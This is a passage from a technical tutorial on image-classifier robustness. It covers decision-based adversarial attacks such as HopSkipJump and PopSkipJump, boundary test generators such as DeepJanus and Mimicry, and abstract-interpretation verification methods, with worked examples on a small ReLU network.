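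Each FAB iteration takes two forward passes through the network and one backward pass, and each restart ends with three more forward passes that refine the crossing by interpolation. A run of 100 iterations with one restart takes 303 passes. A single FAB run gives an estimate for every ε, whereas projected gradient descent needs a separate run for each. Multiplying all the network's scores by a constant doesn't change FAB's result, so FAB avoids the vanishing gradients that cross-entropy causes in a confident network.

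### Exact search through the linear regions

A program can find the nearest boundary point with certainty because a ReLU network divides its input space into flat-sided regions. The margin is linear within each region, so the program can compute the distance from the original input to each crease around the region and to any piece of the decision boundary inside it. The program keeps these distances in a list and always takes the smallest. If that distance belongs to a crease, the program adds the distances for the region on the other side to the list. If it belongs to the decision boundary, the program has found the nearest boundary point and stops.

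From (0.1, 0.4) in the small network, the search goes through these steps:

1. The top triangle has creases at distances 0.212 (to the right triangle) and 0.354 (to the left), and a piece of the boundary at 0.636.
2. The program crosses the crease at 0.212. The right triangle adds a piece of the boundary at 0.6 and a crease at 0.412.
3. It crosses the crease at 0.354. The left triangle contains no boundary and adds another crease at 0.412.
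4. It crosses into the bottom triangle at 0.412 and finds a piece of the boundary at 1.253.
5. The smallest distance left is 0.6, which belongs to the boundary. The nearest point is (0.7, 0.4).

The answer is exact because a straight line from the original to the nearest boundary point crosses only creases that are closer than that point. The program has therefore opened every region on the line by the time it reaches that distance. If it runs out of time at step 4, it has still proven that no boundary point lies within 0.412, so 0.412 is a certified radius.

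The amount of computation depends on how many regions are closer than the boundary. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU switches along one flat surface, and n such surfaces divide a space of d inputs into at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k surfaces from n. With 300 ReLUs, two inputs give at most 45,151 regions and five give at most about 2 × 10^10. An image has more pixels than this network has ReLUs, so the limit becomes 2^300. Each region can also have as many creases as there are ReLUs, and finding the distance to each crease means solving a small optimisation problem.

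Mixed-integer programming, which represents the state of each ReLU by a variable that is either 0 or 1, can also find the exact minimum distance. In 2019, Croce and Hein thought this required too much computation for large, normally trained networks, so they approximated the distance with an attack.

### Boundary Attack

Some classifiers return only a label. A company may offer one as an online service without revealing its scores, let alone its gradients. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced Boundary Attack for this case. It starts from an input that is already misclassified, such as random noise, or from an image of a particular label if the tester wants that label. It then repeats four steps:

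1. Take a random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original the same.
2. If the new point is still misclassified, take a small step towards the original.
3. If the result is also misclassified, keep it.
4. Otherwise return to the previous point.

In the small network, let the original be (0.2, 0) and the current point be (0.8, 0.5). A step of 10 percent towards the original leads to (0.74, 0.45), where the margin is −0.08, so the attack keeps it. Another 10 percent leads to (0.686, 0.405), where the margin is 0.028, so the attack rejects it. A sideways step from (0.74, 0.45) to about (0.85, 0.27) leaves the distance to the original almost unchanged but lowers the margin to −0.3, so the attack can then take more steps towards the original.

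The attack adjusts the lengths of its sideways and inward steps as it runs. Near a flat boundary, about half of all sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary's curvature, and the attack shortens them. The attack has converged when the inward steps have shrunk to almost nothing.

Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on 250 images, using three networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. On all three, its median squared distance from the original image was larger than DeepFool's but smaller than that of the Carlini and Wagner attack, a strong gradient method. The attack achieves distances close to those of gradient methods but needs many more queries, since every rejected step requires running the network without bringing the search closer to the original image.

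### HopSkipJump

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the rejected points as well. The boundary separates the random probes around it into two groups of labels, and the split indicates which way the boundary faces. Each round has three stages:

1. Bisect between the current misclassified point and the original to reach the boundary.
2. Estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary from random probes around this point.
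3. Move in that direction, further into the misclassified side, halving the step until the new point is misclassified.

The second stage draws B random directions u_1, …, u_B of length 1 and runs the classifier at x + δ·u_b for each. It records φ_b = 1 if the probe is misclassified and −1 if it isn't, and averages:

estimate = (φ_1·u_1 + … + φ_B·u_B) / B

For example, four diagonal probes with δ = 0.1 surround the boundary point (0.7, 0). The two on the right are unsafe, so their directions enter the average unchanged, while the two on the left are safe, so their directions are reversed first. The vertical components cancel, and the average points along (1, 0), the direction in which the margin falls fastest.

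Moving away from the original can lead to a boundary point closer to it. Suppose the original is (0.2, 0) and the boundary point is (0.7, 0.5), at a distance of 0.707. The step to the right stops at the edge of the square, at (1, 0.5). The segment from there back to the original crosses the boundary at (0.7, 0.3125), at a distance of 0.590. The next round reduces the distance to 0.537, and the minimum is 0.5.

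Chen and colleagues derive most of the settings from the number of inputs d and the current distance to the original. For Euclidean distance, the probe radius δ is the distance divided by d, and bisection stops when its interval is below d^(−3/2) of the segment's length. This threshold follows from the radius because, in many dimensions, a random probe moves almost entirely parallel to the boundary, and only about 1/√d of its length goes across it. If bisection stopped further from the boundary than that, most probes would have the same label and give little information about the boundary's direction. The attack also subtracts the mean φ value from each φ value to reduce the effect of an uneven split between labels.

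In round t, the method uses 100·√t probes and makes a first attempt at a move whose length is the current distance divided by √t. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so each bisection takes about 18 queries, and 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds.

The estimate from 100 probes is poor. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, give an approximation for the cosine of the angle between the estimated and the true direction. For n probes around a point exactly on the boundary of a noise-free classifier, it reduces to

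expected cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + π(d − 1) / (2n))

With d = 3,072 input dimensions and n = 100 probes, the cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the boundary's normal is 0.14. The angle is about 82 degrees, so the estimated direction is nearly parallel to the boundary. Reducing the angle to 60 degrees takes about 1,600 probes. The attack still makes progress with 100 because the estimate tends to point towards the correct side of the boundary.

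Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump with Boundary Attack and with Opt, which searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. These are the median Euclidean distances for an ImageNet classifier when any wrong label counts:

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Opt | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

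HopSkipJump finds adversarial examples closer to the original input after 5,000 queries than Boundary Attack does after 20,000. Reaching one particular wrong label is much harder than reaching any wrong label. On that task, HopSkipJump's median distance after 20,000 queries was 10.95, compared with 0.96 for the Carlini and Wagner attack, which uses gradients. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump matched the Carlini and Wagner attack after 5,000 to 10,000 queries.

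Chen and colleagues prove that, if the margin is smooth, a version of the method that uses the true gradient converges to a point where the line to the original input is perpendicular to the boundary. The nearest boundary point usually has this property, but other points can too. In the small network, the line from (0.1, 0.4) to (0.55, 0.85) is perpendicular to the boundary, although (0.7, 0.4) is nearer.

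### Noisy labels and PopSkipJump

Some classifiers return different labels for the same input, often because their developers added randomness as a defence against attacks. One wrong label can make a bisection miss the boundary. If the small network's first midpoint, 0.5, were wrongly labelled "unsafe", the search would keep the left half. Every later label would be "safe", so the search would converge on 0.5, where the margin is 0.4. HopSkipJump's bisection takes about 15 runs on a 784-pixel handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test set. If 5 percent of labels are wrong, more than half of these bisections contain at least one error.

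Noise affects the direction estimate less. By the same approximation, if 5 percent of the answers are wrong, reaching a given accuracy takes only 23 percent more probes.

PopSkipJump replaces the bisection with a statistical search. It assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the segment, and treats the curve's centre, its steepness and the background noise as unknown. After each query it updates its estimates of these, then queries the point whose label should be the most informative. Every few queries it calculates whether a better estimate of the centre would save more probes in the next stage than the number of queries needed to get it, and stops the search when it wouldn't. It then draws enough probes to match the accuracy HopSkipJump would have without noise.

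Simon-Gabriel and colleagues changed a fixed share of a digit classifier's labels at random and measured the median distance, divided by the square root of the number of pixels:

| Labels changed | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of 3 answers | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Majority voting nearly solved the problem at 5 percent noise, but it used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump, and at 10 percent it performed worse. The defences that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested, such as randomly switching off neurons or cropping the image, added almost no robustness against PopSkipJump. They did increase the number of queries the attack needed, which could reach a million in the noisiest cases.

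PopSkipJump may return a point slightly on the safe side of the boundary. Before taking measurements, its developers used the true scores to move each returned point to the boundary, which someone with access only to labels can't do.

### Label-only search since 2024

Recent methods are designed to use fewer queries for both bisection and direction estimates. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions without exact bisection by testing both at the same distance. If only one changes the label, that direction is better. From (0, 0) in the small network, the boundary is 0.7 away along (1, 0) and 0.99 away along the diagonal. At a distance of 0.8, the first direction gives an unsafe point and the second a safe one, so two queries are enough to rank them.

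*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) separates methods that move along the boundary, such as HopSkipJump, from ray searches such as Opt, which look for the best direction from the original input. It notes that earlier ray searches had not surpassed boundary methods in query efficiency and had attracted less research. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) points out that boundary methods typically need many queries to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

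Some methods restrict the search to fewer dimensions. CGBA searches for the boundary along a semicircle in a two-dimensional plane, and *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) runs the same kind of search in a compressed representation of the image. Others use only directions in which every pixel changes by the same amount, up or down. RayS, the best-known of these, flips the signs of whole blocks of pixels and keeps the flips that shorten the distance to the boundary. It needs no gradient estimate, but *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) notes that it was designed only for the ℓ∞ norm and for attacks that accept any wrong label.

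*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a chosen label, which many directions never reach. Even in the small network, two of the four sign directions from (0.2, 0) never meet a counterexample. For ImageNet, Yuan and colleagues took the signs of the difference between the original image and another image, then checked 200 points along the resulting ray. They found that 10.1 percent of rays reached the chosen label when the other image had that label, compared with 0.5 percent when it had a different one.

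GuidedRay therefore starts from images with the chosen label, varies them to get diverse directions, and tests each one with a single query. Once a direction reaches the label, GuidedRay uses RayS's procedure to shorten the change. Yuan and colleagues report a higher success rate than five other attacks at 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries, including on networks trained to resist attacks. These are the developers' own results for chosen-label attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel, and they don't show that ray search is better for Euclidean distance or for finding the nearest image with any wrong label.

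### Minimum distance as a measure of robustness

Every distance these attacks find is an upper bound on the true minimum. DeepFool's distance of 0.636 from (0.1, 0.4) shows that the small network fails there at ε = 0.636, but not that it is robust at smaller ε. The possible error depends on how much the distance to the boundary varies with direction. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured this variation in subspaces of increasing dimension and found that the boundary distance grew with each added dimension, fastest over the first few. The variation was smaller in an adversarially trained network (one trained on attacked images).

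*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reduces the error by running several minimum-distance attacks and keeping the smallest distance for each image. The pool has seven gradient-based methods and does not include DeepFool or FAB. The paper uses these distances to plot the share of images that remain correctly classified at each ε. If three correctly classified images have distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, that share is two thirds at ε = 0.2 and one third at ε = 0.4.

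The usual benchmark, AutoAttack, is a fixed sequence of four attacks that tests one ε at a time. Scionis and colleagues found that the choice of ε affects which defence looks best. On CIFAR-10 with Euclidean distance, changing ε moved 17 defences by at least five places in the ranking.

They divided a fixed number of forward and backward passes among the attacks, choosing the shares on 17 networks and testing them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes per image, their combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks for Euclidean distance and on 10 for the ℓ∞ norm. The differences for ℓ∞ were mostly a fraction of a percentage point.

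The scoring may favour Scionis and colleagues' combination. It measures how close each method comes to the smallest distances found by a pool of seven attacks, which does not include AutoAttack. AutoAttack also produces no distances, so they had to reconstruct its curve from runs at ten values of ε. A score of 100 percent would mean only that a method does as well as the whole pool, and all seven attacks can miss the same nearby boundary point.

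## Generating realistic test inputs near the boundary

A specification needs a set of allowed inputs, but nobody can write that set as a formula for a system that works from camera images. Even a 28 by 28 greyscale image can take about 10^1888 forms, and nearly all of them look like noise. A network still gives every one of them a label, just as an animal classifier names an animal when given a photograph of a car. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, therefore define an input as valid if a human can confidently give it one of the task's labels.

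Every image in a box of small pixel changes around one photograph still looks like the photograph, so the images are realistic. But the box leaves out most of what a camera will capture, such as a sharper bend or unfamiliar handwriting. Riccio and Tonella consider pixel changes more relevant to security testing, where an attacker makes them on purpose, than to finding failures in normal use.

Boundary testing instead searches the parameters of a program or network that produces images. In an input model, these parameters might be the control points of a curve that a program draws. In a generative model, they are a point in the latent space, a list of numbers that the network turns into an image resembling its training data. In both cases, a small change in the parameters can alter the shape of a digit or the course of a road.

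### DeepJanus and frontier pairs

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) introduced DeepJanus, a tool that looks for pairs of similar inputs where a system behaves correctly on one and incorrectly on the other. Riccio and Tonella call a set of such pairs the frontier of behaviours.

For handwritten digits, DeepJanus traces an MNIST image as smooth curves, moves one of the control points that define them, and draws the result as a new image. For lane keeping, it moves the control points of a road. The driving simulator BeamNG renders the road, and a network steers the car from the simulated camera image. The road must fit in a square of fixed size, must not cross itself, and must start and end in different places.

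DeepJanus gives each input a score that works like the margin. For a digit, the score is the classifier's confidence in the correct label minus its highest confidence in any other. For a road, it is half the lane width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane centre, so it is negative if the car leaves the lane. DeepJanus then multiplies the scores of the two inputs in a pair. In the small network with c = 1.4, the inputs (0.5, 0) and (0.6, 0) have margins of 0.4 and 0.2, while (0.8, 0) and (0.9, 0) have margins of −0.2 and −0.4. Both pairs have a product of 0.08. Only a pair on opposite sides of the boundary gives a negative product. The tool minimises the product but replaces every value of 0 or less with −1, so pushing a pair deeper into the unsafe region doesn't reduce it further.

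A second function, which the tool maximises, spreads the pairs along the frontier:

quality = (distance to the nearest pair already found) − k · (distance between the two members)

Suppose k is 0.1 and the tool has already found the pair (0.69, 0.5) and (0.71, 0.5). A new pair at (0.69, 0) and (0.71, 0) scores 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.498. An equally tight pair at x2 = 0.45 scores only 0.048, because it is just 0.05 away from the pair already found.

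The search is evolutionary and runs as follows:

1. Copy an input that the system handles correctly, and change one of the two copies.
2. Run the system on both members of each pair and compute the two functions.
3. Store a frontier pair in an archive if it is far enough from every stored pair. Otherwise it competes with its nearest neighbour, and the pair whose members are closer together stays.
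4. Change one member of each of the better pairs, replace some of the worst pairs with fresh ones, and repeat from step 2.

Riccio and Tonella used 100 pairs and 4,000 generations for digits, and 12 pairs and 100 generations for roads, where every evaluation is a simulated drive.

The experiments covered a well-trained and a poorly trained version of both a digit classifier and a lane keeper. The weaker classifier was trained with too low a learning rate, and the weaker lane keeper was trained on a single wavy road instead of 30 varied types. Twenty crowd workers then named the digits in a sample of the misclassified images, with one worker per image. An image counted as valid if the worker named the digit it had started from, so this check covers both whether the image is valid and whether its label still holds. A road counted as valid if its tightest bend met the American highway guideline,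 a radius of at least 47 feet at 15 miles per hour.

| System | Failing inputs checked | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 99.11% test accuracy | 90 | 69 | 21 |
| Digits, 84.34% test accuracy | 90 | 82 | 8 |
| Lane keeping, varied training roads | 142 | 1 | 141 |
| Lane keeping, one training road | 229 | 56 | 173 |

Riccio and Tonella expect a good system to start failing only where inputs stop being valid. The lane-keeping results fit this well, since the one valid road on which the better system failed exceeded the minimum radius by only 0.371 feet. The digit results fit it less well, because people could still read 77 percent of the images that the better classifier got wrong. But people were less sure of their answers for these valid images, with an average confidence of 0.46 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.52 for the valid images that the weaker classifier got wrong.

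DeepJanus also measures the average distance from the frontier to a simple reference input, such as a straight road. For the misclassified digits, this distance was 10.60 for the better system and 10.33 for the weaker one, a small but statistically significant difference. For the roads on which the car left the lane, the difference was not significant. People distinguished the digit classifiers more clearly when they compared pairs of failing digits, one from each classifier. Both assessors found the weaker classifier's digit easier to read in 77 pairs and the better classifier's digit easier to read in 4.

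### Mimicry and style mixing

DeepJanus needs an input model, but there is no convenient set of control points for photographs of things like sharks and ostriches. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) uses a generative model instead. Their tool, Mimicry, relies on StyleGAN, an image generator that first converts random numbers into a latent vector with several layers. In the version they describe, the first three layers mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the last ones control colour.

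Mimicry generates an image of a chosen class, for example a 5, and runs the classifier on it. If the second most probable label is 6, it generates a 6 and mixes the two latent vectors layer by layer:

new layer = κ · (layer of the 5) + (1 − κ) · (layer of the 6)

Each layer has its own weight κ, so the generated image can take its shape mainly from one image and its colour from the other. An evolutionary optimiser adjusts the weights to bring the classifier's probabilities for the two labels, p1 and p2, as close together as possible. It minimises |p1 − p2| / (p1 + p2), which is 0.56 for probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 and 0.02 for 0.48 and 0.46. A second objective favours weights that differ from those already tried. The target label can change during the search if another label's probability comes closer to that of the original label.

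The experiments covered five WideResNet-50-2 classifiers, each for a different dataset: MNIST digits, FashionMNIST clothing, SVHN house numbers, CIFAR-10, and ten animal classes from ImageNet. The baselines were DeepJanus, which could handle only the first three datasets, and Sinvad, which compresses an image into a latent vector, adds random noise to the vector, and rebuilds the image from it. Each tool could run the classifier up to 15,000 times per test input.

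Weißl and colleagues measured how far the classifier's probabilities were from an even split between two labels. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are 0.14 from 0.5 and 0.5. Mimicry came closer to an even split than both baselines on every dataset, although its lead over Sinvad on MNIST was not statistically significant. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Sinvad stopped after using the minimum of its budget, which may partly explain why it did much worse there. Mimicry was much slower, taking about 80 seconds per 15,000 runs on the smaller images, compared with 3 to 5 seconds for Sinvad.

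This distance doesn't measure how much the image has changed, unlike the distances that label-only boundary searches minimise, and Mimicry sets no limit on that change. Mimicry's final image may lie on either side of the boundary, so a successful search may not produce a misclassification.

For the human check, about 20 people per dataset looked at ten images from each tool and selected every class they recognised. The table gives the share of answers that named any class in the task, followed by the share that named the original class.

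| Dataset | Mimicry | Sinvad | DeepJanus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97% / 46% | 79% / 36% | 83% / 69% |
| FashionMNIST | 94% / 42% | 76% / 27% | 82% / 27% |
| SVHN | 87% / 24% | 67% / 13% | 79% / 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% / 47% | 59% / 26% | not applicable |
| ImageNet | 71% / 19% | 71% / 24% | not applicable |

Mimicry's images therefore failed the validity check in 3 to 29 percent of answers, and most answers no longer named the original class. On MNIST, 42 percent of answers named the target class instead. When people are split between 5 and 6, a classifier that is equally split hasn't made an obvious mistake, so a tester can't count the image as a failure, although it does show where the classifier's boundary lies.

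### Errors made by the generator

A generator can also cause false alarms. Suppose a search starts from an image of a 5 and changes the latent vector until the image clearly shows a 6. The classifier correctly outputs 6, but the tool records a misclassification because it compares the output with the original label, 5.

Test generators often produce images that no longer show the original digit. In 2022, Riccio and Tonella had 220 people check misclassified images from five generators, with two people per image, and left out images whose validity the two disagreed on. On SVHN, 90 percent of Sinvad's images were valid house numbers, but only 9 percent of the valid ones still showed the original digit. At most about 6 of its 100 reported failures were therefore confirmed mistakes by the classifier. DLFuzz, which makes slight pixel changes, kept the label in 99 percent of its valid MNIST images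 but only 50 percent of its valid SVHN images.

Better generators help with complex images. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, ran the same evolutionary search with three kinds of generator, and 364 people checked the results. One kind was a diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise. In these examples from their results, an image counts as valid only if both of its assessors accepted it:

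| Task and generator | Search steps | Misclassified | Valid | Valid with original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, diffusion model | small | 66 | 26 | 15 |
| SVHN, diffusion model | large | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial network | large | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion model | large | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet pizza, diffusion model | large | 73 | 73 | 63 |

On SVHN, larger steps raised the number of reported failures from 66 to 95 but cut the number of confirmed failures from 15 to 4. Comparing tools by misclassifications alone would have ranked the worse setting higher.

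Riccio and Tonella designed DeepJanus around pairs of inputs partly to limit this problem, reasoning that a failing input close to one the system handles correctly is likely to be valid. This didn't work on SVHN, where people in the 2022 study accepted 61 percent of DeepJanus's images, but only 9 percent of those kept their label. The study attributes such failures to a poor input model, since curves that suit white digits on a black background don't represent photographs of house numbers well.

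Mimicry first checks that the classifier gives the initial image the intended label, and draws another if it doesn't. Weißl and colleagues discard the mislabeled images because they already count as failures, but some may be the generator's errors, and the classifier's output doesn't distinguish the two. Their main evidence against the objection is the human study, which supports Mimicry on simple images but much less on ImageNet. They acknowledge that producing unambiguous high-resolution boundary images is still an open problem, and suggest using language models as additional judges.

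Automatic filters can replace only part of the human work. Riccio and Tonella tested two filters that reject images unlike the training data, and the filters agreed with people 78 percent of the time on average. On ImageNet, both filters accepted every image, including four from Sinvad that both human assessors had rejected. Neither filter checks whether an image still matches its original label.

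Two studies from 2026 approach the problem differently. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, pull Mimicry's latent vectors towards their average, which makes the images more typical but less varied:

new vector = average + ψ · (vector − average)

With ψ = 1, which leaves the vector unchanged, two assessors accepted 11 of 25 MNIST test cases as valid examples of the original digit. They accepted 20 with ψ = 0.6 and 17 with ψ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the number accepted rose from 13 to 17 at ψ = 0.6. The assessors knew which class each image was supposed to show, so they may have been more willing to accept it than people who had to name the class themselves.

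*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) pairs each starting image with examples from other classes and moves the image towards them in latent space. It treats a changed prediction as a signal for the tester to examine, without claiming that the classifier was wrong. This weaker claim answers the objection, but someone must still decide which signals are real failures.

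### Using the frontier in development

Under ISO/PAS 21448, a safety standard for assisted and autonomous driving, developers should identify unsafe situations and show that they are sufficiently implausible. A frontier gives engineers concrete cases to examine. The weaker lane keeper left its lane on 56 valid roads with bends that it should handle, so the likely cause is its narrow training data. After retraining, the developer can search again and check whether the failures have moved to sharper bends. For a classifier, Mimicry's pairs show which classes the network confuses and what kind of image lies between them.

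Finding only one valid failure for the better lane keeper doesn't prove that it can drive every other valid road. DeepJanus tested a finite number of roads, all flat, with two lanes of fixed width, on a clear day. Its archive can also leave out valid failures, because when two frontier pairs are close together, the tool keeps the one whose members are more alike, even if only the discarded pair contains a valid road.

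Gaps in the tests are harder to see with a generative model than with a road model. Mimicry's generator learns from the same data as the classifier, so a type of scene missing from that data is likely to be missing from the tests as well. A road model has parameters with limits that an engineer can write down, which makes a formal specification possible, but a proof over those parameters would have to cover the renderer and the car's movement as well as the network.

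## Bounding all outputs at once with abstract domains

Abstract interpretation covers the whole input set in one calculation, rather than testing one input at a time as a search does. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977 to prove facts about ordinary programs. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) lists nine current neural network verifiers that use some version of it, either alone or inside a larger search.

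### From one layer to a proof

The calculation has three steps:

1. Enclose the allowed inputs in a simple shape.
2. For each layer in turn, compute a new shape that contains everything the layer can produce from the current shape.
3. Find the lowest margin in the final shape. If it is 0 or more, the property holds for every allowed input.

An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as boxes, and each domain needs a rule for every type of layer. Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, define a sound rule by the condition

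F(γ(z)) ⊆ γ(F#(z)) for every shape z

Here γ(z) is the set of points in the shape, F is the real layer and F# is the rule. Running the layer on any point in the shape must give a result in the shape that the rule returns. If every rule is sound, the final shape contains every output the network can produce from the allowed inputs, so a successful check proves the safety property.

A check can fail even when the property holds, because the negative margin may belong to an output that no allowed input produces. The calculation also gives a highest margin, and if that is negative, every allowed input is a counterexample. If only the lowest margin is negative, the answer is "unknown".

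### Boxes

The box domain, also called the interval domain or interval bound propagation, stores the lowest and highest value of each neuron. In an affine layer, the lowest value of a weighted sum uses the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight. The highest value uses the opposite ends. A ReLU turns the range from l to u into the range from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

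In the small network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2. The sum of the two outputs is at most 4, so the margin is at least c − 4. This proves the property for c = 4.5. For c = 3.5 the bound is −0.5, which neither proves nor disproves the property, although the true minimum margin is 1.5.

The first ReLU outputs 2 only at (1, 1), and the second outputs 2 only at (1, −1). A box keeps the two ranges separately, so it includes the pair (2, 2), which no input produces. In a deep network, each later layer's rule starts from a box that is already too large, and the excess tends to grow with each layer. But boxes need only two matrix multiplications per layer, so the whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

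### Zonotopes

A zonotope represents each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of shared variables, often called noise symbols, that each range from −1 to 1. Because neurons share symbols, terms can cancel. For example, if x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, the inputs to the two ReLUs are e1 + e2 and e1 − e2, and the e2 terms cancel in their sum, leaving 2·e1. The rule for affine layers is exact because it only adds and multiplies coefficients.

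A stable ReLU, whose input can't change sign, is also exact. For an unstable one with inputs between l and u, Tsao (2024), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification by Abstract Interpretation*, gives the rule

ReLU(z) → λ·z + μ + μ·e_new, with λ = u / (u − l) and μ = −u·l / (2(u − l))

This describes a band between two parallel lines of slope λ. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower one passes through the origin. The new symbol e_new sets the position within the band.

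In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both 1/2. The two ReLUs become

- ½·e1 + ½·e2 + ½ + ½·e3
- ½·e1 − ½·e2 + ½ + ½·e4

The e2 terms cancel, so the sum is 1 + e1 + ½·e3 + ½·e4. This sum lies between −1 and 3, so the margin is at least c − 3.

Tsao works through another network with two inputs, x1 between 1 and 2 and x2 between 2 and 3, and the output

−ReLU(0.8·x1 − 0.7·x2) + 0.4·ReLU(0.6·x1 + 0.5·x2)

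The property is that the output is at least 0.5, and it holds because the real minimum is 0.64. Zonotopes prove it, with a range of about 0.55 to 1.15. Boxes give a range from 0.44 to 1.08, which doesn't prove it, because they combine the highest value of the first ReLU, which needs x1 = 2, with the lowest value of the second, which needs x1 = 1.

The zonotope's upper bound is further above the real maximum of 1.08 than the box's. In the small network, the zonotope also allows a sum of −1, although two ReLU outputs can't add up to less than 0. Both ranges are sound, so a tool can compute both and keep the tighter bound at each end.

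Zonotopes take more computation than boxes because every unstable ReLU adds a symbol. In a network with 784 inputs, each neuron after 1,000 unstable ReLUs has up to 1,784 coefficients, so propagating the zonotope through one affine layer takes about as much computation as running that layer on 1,784 input vectors.

### Linear bounds: DeepPoly and CROWN

Two groups developed almost the same method, CROWN in 2018 and DeepPoly in 2019, and LeCates and Wu treat them as equivalent. It places each unstable ReLU between two lines:

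α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

The upper line is the same as the zonotope's. The lower line passes through the origin and can have any slope α from 0 to 1. The usual choice is α = 1 if u ≥ −l and α = 0 otherwise, which leaves the smaller area between the lines.

The method then works backwards from the output. In the small network, with z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, the upper line is z/2 + 1, and the calculation is as follows:

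1. Start with the margin, c − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2).
2. Both ReLUs have a negative coefficient, so replace each with its upper line. The margin is at least c − 2 − z1/2 − z2/2.
3. Substitute the formulas for z1 and z2. The x2 terms cancel, and the margin is at least c − 2 − x1.
4. Take the lowest value on the square, which is c − 3 at x1 = 1.

A ReLU with a positive coefficient would use its lower line in step 2. The order of the steps matters, because replacing each ReLU with its highest value before the substitution would give the box bound, c − 4.

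The linear bounds prove the property for c = 3.5. For c = 2.5, they give a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, although the true minimum is 0.5. The linear formula reaches −0.5 at (1, 0), for example, where the upper lines put each ReLU's output at 1.5 but the actual output is 1. Running the network once on (1, 0) shows that it is a spurious counterexample. The point is still a good guess, since it is a real counterexample when c = 1.4.

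According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. But the lines for each ReLU depend on l and u, and the simplest way to get tight values for these is to run the same procedure from every hidden layer. In an ACAS Xu network, the final pass goes back through six ReLU layers, and the passes that bound the inputs of the second to sixth layers go through another 15 in total (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5). The first layer needs no pass because boxes are exact there. A faster variant, CROWN-IBP, uses boxes for all the inner ranges and runs only the final pass, but its bounds are looser.

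### Star sets

A star set uses the same kind of formula as a zonotope but allows any linear constraints on the variables, so it can represent any flat-sided convex shape. Like zonotopes, star sets pass through affine layers without approximation error.

For an unstable ReLU there are two rules. The exact rule cuts the star where the ReLU's input is 0, sets the output to 0 on the inactive side and continues with two stars. The small network ends with four stars, one for each triangle of the square, and the lowest margin is c − 2, the true value. With n unstable ReLUs, however, there can be up to 2^n stars. The approximate rule keeps a single star and introduces a variable y for the output, with the constraints

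y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

These constraints form a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. CROWN can use only one lower line, while a star set includes both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. The drawback is that finding the range of a single neuron requires solving two linear programs, which grow with every unstable ReLU. The verifier NNV uses star sets.

On the small network the methods compare as follows:

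| Method | Range for the margin | c = 4.5 | c = 3.5 | c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | c − 4 to c | proven | unknown | unknown |
| Zonotopes | c − 3 to c + 1 | proven | proven | unknown |
| CROWN, usual slopes | c − 3 to c + 2 | proven | proven | unknown |
| Star sets, approximate | c − 3 to c | proven | proven | unknown |
| Star sets, exact | c − 2 to c | proven | proven | proven |

### Optimising the slopes

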